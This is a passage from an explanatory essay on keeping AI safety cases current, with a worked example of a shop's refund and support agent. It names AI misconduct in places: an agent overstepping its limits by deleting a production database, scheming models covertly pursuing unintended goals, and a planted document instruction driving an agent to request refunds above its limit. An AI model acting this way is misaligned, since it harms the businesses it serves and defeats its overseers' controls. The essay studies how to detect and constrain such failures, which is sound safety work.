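Two later projects automate more of the revision. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI-26), Zhao stores each safety claim as a machine-readable record of the property, its measured value, the method and conditions of measurement, and a fingerprint of the exact file tested. When someone combines or changes components, rules calculate the new values, and only the claims that depend on the change need to be checked again.

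Zhao built a prototype and applied it to one example, a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents that are 95 per cent accurate. Engineers add 2,000 that are 80 per cent accurate, and the software records an accuracy of 92 per cent for the whole collection. After release, a monitoring service detects a rise in the share of wrong answers from 2 to 5 per cent. The policy requires an alert at 3 per cent and an automatic return to the previous version above 4 per cent.

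Both steps would fail the shop in important cases. An average suits accuracy, but an attacker needs only one planted review, which among 10,000 documents would lower the average by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A rollback is the right response to a bad release, but the previous version of the chatbot would probably do no better here, because Zhao attributes the rise in wrong answers to users who began asking about topics the collection didn't cover well. For values that nobody can measure, Zhao suggests requiring an expert's signed review before the software can proceed, but the prototype doesn't test this.

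In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) start from mathematical proof. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store, slows down when radiation rises and stops when the radiation becomes critical. They describe the robot's controller as a set of states and use software to explore every sequence of states the description allows. A second program calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves changes to the list of properties the second program checks, a plugin repeats the calculation and rebuilds that part of the safety case.

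Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the design stage, in which engineers still link the first program's results by hand. The stages for monitoring the robot in use and handling later changes are only planned. The plan gives each claim an estimate of the effort needed to renew its evidence, a feature worth copying because it lets staff decide what to redo first. At the shop, for example, checking the gateway's rules takes milliseconds, while a new round of fraud tests takes testers days.

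The proofs cover only the description of the controller, so someone must show separately that the real robot matches it. The rebuilt argument has one branch for each property on the engineers' list, so it can't show whether a property is missing from that list.

### R-BED and evidence that expires

Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey, which found that engineers' methods for assessing changes tend to be too pessimistic and discard more evidence than a change has affected. Srivastava's *R-BED* framework (2026) is meant to discard evidence in proportion to the change's effect.

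Each piece of evidence gets a record of the exact configuration that testers used, including the model, prompt, tools, permissions and data sources. The record also has a date by which somebody must review it and, where appropriate, a date on which it expires. It lists the components on which the evidence depends and how strongly. When one of these changes, the effect follows from a table of defaults:

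| How strongly the evidence depends on the component | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

When evidence is marked "review", a person confirms that it still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing authorization until a set deadline, but nobody may use it to give the agent more power. When evidence is invalid, any claim it supported becomes "unresolved", and the official in charge must reconsider the authorization. An authorization may not outlast the evidence it depends on. If a record lists no dependencies, any change above the smallest size triggers a retest, so a team gains nothing by leaving the list empty.

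Srivastava works through a refund agent much like the shop's, with invented numbers. In 3 of 20 trials, an instruction planted in a document makes the agent request a refund above its limit. A check on the server is supposed to stop such requests, and none of 25 forced attempts gets past it. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7 per cent. The maximum acceptable rate, fixed before the test, is 10 per cent, so the claim that the check stops these requests stays unresolved. After engineers add an independent control, a reviewer from elsewhere in the same organisation makes 60 attempts, and again none succeeds. The upper bound falls to 6 per cent, and the claim counts as supported for that configuration. The agent still gets only a 30-day pilot on 5 per cent of customers' requests, because there is no evidence from real use.

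Under this rule, the shop's own approval has a weakness. Two successes in 400 attempts is a rate of 0.5 per cent, but the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.8 per cent. At $100 a refund, the expected loss could be as high as $1.80 per attempt, so a claim of "at most 50 cents" would be unresolved. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, more tests will bring the upper end of the expected loss closer to 50 cents but can't be expected to bring it below that. The manager can accept a larger loss, such as $2 per attempt, or cut the refund limit to $25, which lowers the upper end to about 45 cents.

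The table of defaults suits ordinary software better than models. In Srivastava's example, a small edit to the system prompt affects no evidence. Most teams would have called Anthropic's one-line limit on the length of Claude Code's answers a small edit, but one evaluation later showed a drop in quality. The shop should classify prompt changes by the results of a behavioural test, not by their length. Srivastava also does not specify what happens when many small changes accumulate, and advises each organisation to set its own limit.

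The paper says that none of this has empirical support. A script reproduces the example's arithmetic, but the software package Srivastava has released doesn't include the expiry and invalidation rules. Seven hypotheses have yet to be tested, including whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost.

### A safety case for the support agent

If the manager accepts an expected loss of $2 per attempted fraud, the top claim could be "For the next 90 days, wrongful refunds will cost no more than $2 per attempted fraud on average, and the agent will not give a customer's details to anyone else." Each of the six approved conditions becomes a claim below it.

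| Claim | Best evidence | What it establishes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model, prompt and settings are the ones the testers used | Configuration comparison, plus a daily test of the supplier's endpoint | The shop's files match the baseline, and the model answers much as it did in the week of the approval | A fault that affects few of the supplier's requests, or a setting that nobody recorded |
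| 2. The agent has two tools and can refund at most $100 | Policy proof, plus attempts to call the tools without the gateway | The gateway's rules permit no larger refund | A payment password stored elsewhere, or a tool that starts reading cents as dollars |
| 3. It reads only help articles and the customer's own orders | Configuration comparison of sources and role, plus an hourly request for another customer's test order | The sources are the approved ones, and that test order was out of reach | An outsider's text inside an approved article, or a route to orders that the test doesn't try |
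| 4. It can't send anything to an outside address | Behavioural test: an hourly attempt, directly and through each internal service | The routes that the program tried were closed at that time | A route the program doesn't know |
| 5. Only signed-in customers can reach it | Outside scan of every listed endpoint | Those endpoints refuse anonymous callers | A forgotten test endpoint, or a stolen account |
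| 6. The model can't get at the database through the lookup tool | Behavioural tests by skilled attackers, plus human review of new research | Those attackers failed with the methods they had | A new method, a more capable model, or an ability the testers failed to draw out |

The fraud tests support the part of the top claim about money only if claims 1, 2, 3 and 5 also hold, because the expected loss depends on the model, the refund limit, the agent's sources and who can reach the agent. The part about customers' details depends on all six claims except the one about the refund limit.

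Because the dependencies are written down, the shop can match its response to the change. If the daily test suggests that the supplier has swapped the model, claims 1 and 6 and the fraud tests lose their support, which leaves both parts of the top claim unresolved. The policy proof, the network test and the outside scan don't depend on the model, so the shop doesn't have to repeat them. If somebody opens an endpoint that doesn't require a login, the shop loses claim 5 and both parts of the top claim, but repairing the endpoint restores them within the hour, much faster than new fraud tests could be done.

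#### The weakest claim

The evidence is strongest for the gateway's rules and weakest for the model. A policy proof covers every request the rules could receive. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends using formal proof on the parts around a model when engineers can specify how those parts should behave. It describes direct proofs about large models as impractical for now, because the models are so large and nobody can write down everything they should do. A network test or scan is weaker than a proof because it covers only particular routes at particular moments, but a program can repeat it throughout the day.

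No program can do the same for claim 6, because rerunning last spring's attacks every night wouldn't reveal that a researcher has published a better one. Somebody has to read the research, and the judgement can become outdated even if nothing changes at the shop, as happened at the UK AI Security Institute.

Leading developers have the same difficulty despite their far greater resources. For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer measure how capable it was. Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

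Unlike Anthropic, the shop can redesign its system so that less depends on claim 6. If the lookup tool connects to the database with an account that can read only the current customer's orders, a model that breaks through the tool can still read only those orders. Srivastava's invented agent has such a control, and 60 forced attempts to reach another account all fail. The shop would still depend on the database software to enforce the limit, but engineers can test that limit directly, regardless of the model's capabilities.

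### Time spent outside the envelope

How much a faster check is worth depends on how often harmful changes happen and how long each one lasts. If h is the number of harmful changes a month, b the share that the shop blocks before they take effect, d the interval between checks and r the time needed for a repair, the expected time outside the envelope each month is

h × (1 − b) × (d/2 + r)

The interval is halved because, on average, half of it passes between a change made at a random moment and the next check. All the numbers below are illustrative.

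| | Daily check | Blocking, with a check every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes a month | 2 | 2 |
| Share blocked beforehand | None | 90% |
| Average time until the check finds the change | 12 hours | 2.5 minutes |
| Time to repair or reverse it | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| Time outside the envelope each month | 32 hours (about 4%) | 1.5 minutes |

The improvement is roughly 1,300-fold. Blocking through policy comparisons and canary releases accounts for a factor of ten, and faster detection and repair account for the rest. An agent can still do harm in a minute and a half, since the one at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds.

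The formula assumes that the check covers whichever condition fails. Suppose that one harmful change in ten affects something that the shop neither blocks nor checks, such as a kind of document nobody considered, and that it lasts until the authorization comes up for renewal. With a renewal every 90 days, such a change lasts 45 days on average. The shop gets 0.2 of them a month, which adds

0.2 × 45 days = 9 days

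or 216 hours a month, if no two overlap. The total under the daily check is then about 245 hours a month, and the five-minute check reduces it only to 216. Even if just one change in 100 escapes the checks, the shop spends more than 21 hours a month outside the envelope, and the estimate of a minute and a half is wrong by a factor of more than 800. This is still optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewers notice the problem at the renewal.

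Anthropic had a gap of this kind for eleven months. Its classifiers, smaller models that block requests for help with biological weapons, didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the company's August 2026 Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

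A flag meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging for this traffic. A count of blocked requests would have been zero, just as it would on a day when nobody asked for anything dangerous. Comparing the system with its baseline would also have missed the gap, which had existed since Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards. Anthropic could have found it by testing every route to the models with a harmless request that the classifier is known to block, and raising an alarm if an answer came back.

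Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and staff who read the most suspicious ones found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. This is a sensible way to revise a safety case, because the people and processes that missed one gap may have missed others.

### Objections to safety cases

When a safety case updates itself, managers can come to treat it as a dashboard. After a few months of good readings, they may stop asking whether it tracks the right things. This problem is older than AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the safety engineers' term *paper safety* for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise to confirm what everyone already believes. It reports that Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considers safety cases bad for a company's thinking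 and would have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Automation could make paper safety worse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns of an overload of live data and notes that companies lack common standards for handling it.

Supporters reply that critics can challenge an argument once it is written down. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes this its main defence of safety cases, since a developer or an outsider who can see each step of an assessment can also see which step is weak. An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case offers some evidence for this. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four months of working time on the review, which they report in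 *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

One of DeepMind's premises was that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops anyone less stealthy. Barrett and colleagues responded with two accidents that involved no stealth, only access to a system that could do great damage and controls that failed. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

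The CrowdStrike example is strong, but Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers chose for "severe" because DeepMind hadn't defined the word. A deliberate saboteur might also face more scrutiny than an engineer making a routine update. Still, the reviewers could dispute the premise only because DeepMind had written it down, and no indicator attached to the case would have prompted anyone to question it. The shop could adopt this kind of review by giving someone outside the product team a week, before each renewal, to challenge the argument itself with the indicators switched off.

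Another objection is that a company can choose indicators it expects to pass. The shop's product team could count only confirmed leaks and set the threshold for refused calls where it never triggers. A company can also change a threshold that would restrict it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In its August report, the company concedes that its models may give significant help but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but when the change comes as the models approach the old threshold, a reader can't tell whether the company made it for that reason or because it was convenient.

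R-BED counters this by requiring whoever runs a test to set the threshold beforehand, and by requiring more evidence than the building team's own when the consequences could be severe. The indicators on indicators proposed by Ratiu and colleagues would also help, because they would reveal that a set of indicators had failed if it stayed green through a real loss. However, they would reveal this only after the loss, and a company that chooses its own indicators can presumably choose its reviewers too.

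#### Safe because it was built that way

Feakins and colleagues' most fundamental objection is that frontier developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the practice. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case with the first design and maintain it until they retire the system. They trust an aircraft engine mainly because a long series of decisions made failure unlikely, and tests confirm that it is. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI models mostly begin when the model is finished and conclude that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. In one published template, a claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results would be enough.

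On this view, revising a safety case throughout a system's life is not new, and calling it "dynamic" corrects a recent misunderstanding. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for training and deployment, because early training decisions affect later risks.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the work they criticise does discuss development. Developers can also reply that nobody yet knows how to design a model's behaviour the way an engineer designs a turbine blade, so they have to rely more on tests. This is true of the model but much less true of everything around it. The shop had no say in how the supplier trained the model, but it chose the database account, the gateway and the network. Feakins and colleagues want arguments that the agent can't read other customers' orders because of how engineers built the lookup tool, and they distrust arguments that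 it didn't do so in 400 attempts.

### What developers publish about their own limits

Anyone who relies on a published safety case needs to know when to stop relying on it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that DeepMind's safety case was more explicit than most about its argument and some of the doubts it faced, but they ask for it to state and justify how long it is valid, and to include a section on what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They consider this fundamental because the developer is working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case depends on. For example, awareness of its own situation makes a model more useful, but it is also one of the two abilities that a scheming model would need, according to DeepMind.

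The safety case also didn't fully specify the system. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether it covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Unless the case defines these limits, nobody can tell when the system has left its safety envelope. It was even unclear whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release the model or had written it as research.

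Anthropic issues Risk Reports at intervals and published the first in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes them as an account of the models' safety "at the time of publication", so they resemble the dated approvals of government systems more than an argument tied to live measurements. The policy also envisages review by outside experts.

The August report is the clearest public example so far of a developer revising such a verdict. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk that its models posed as "very low". After discovering the unfiltered contractor traffic, it changed that past rating to "low" and explained that the February report had not covered the contractors' platforms. It also raised its current rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.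 Anthropic made both revisions in response to events, months after the conditions had failed, and senior staff disagreed about the second. It also had one of its own models compare the draft with internal documents, and published the model's criticism that one section was more reassuring than the record justified. According to The Next Web, the trust that helps govern the company can demand an outside audit of these reports but has not done so.

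Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to state the conditions that would undermine their justification, but they send the report containing those conditions to the AI Office. Even a clearly stated condition achieves little if nothing happens when it fails. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach agreed danger thresholds, in some cases by making the promise depend on what competitors do.
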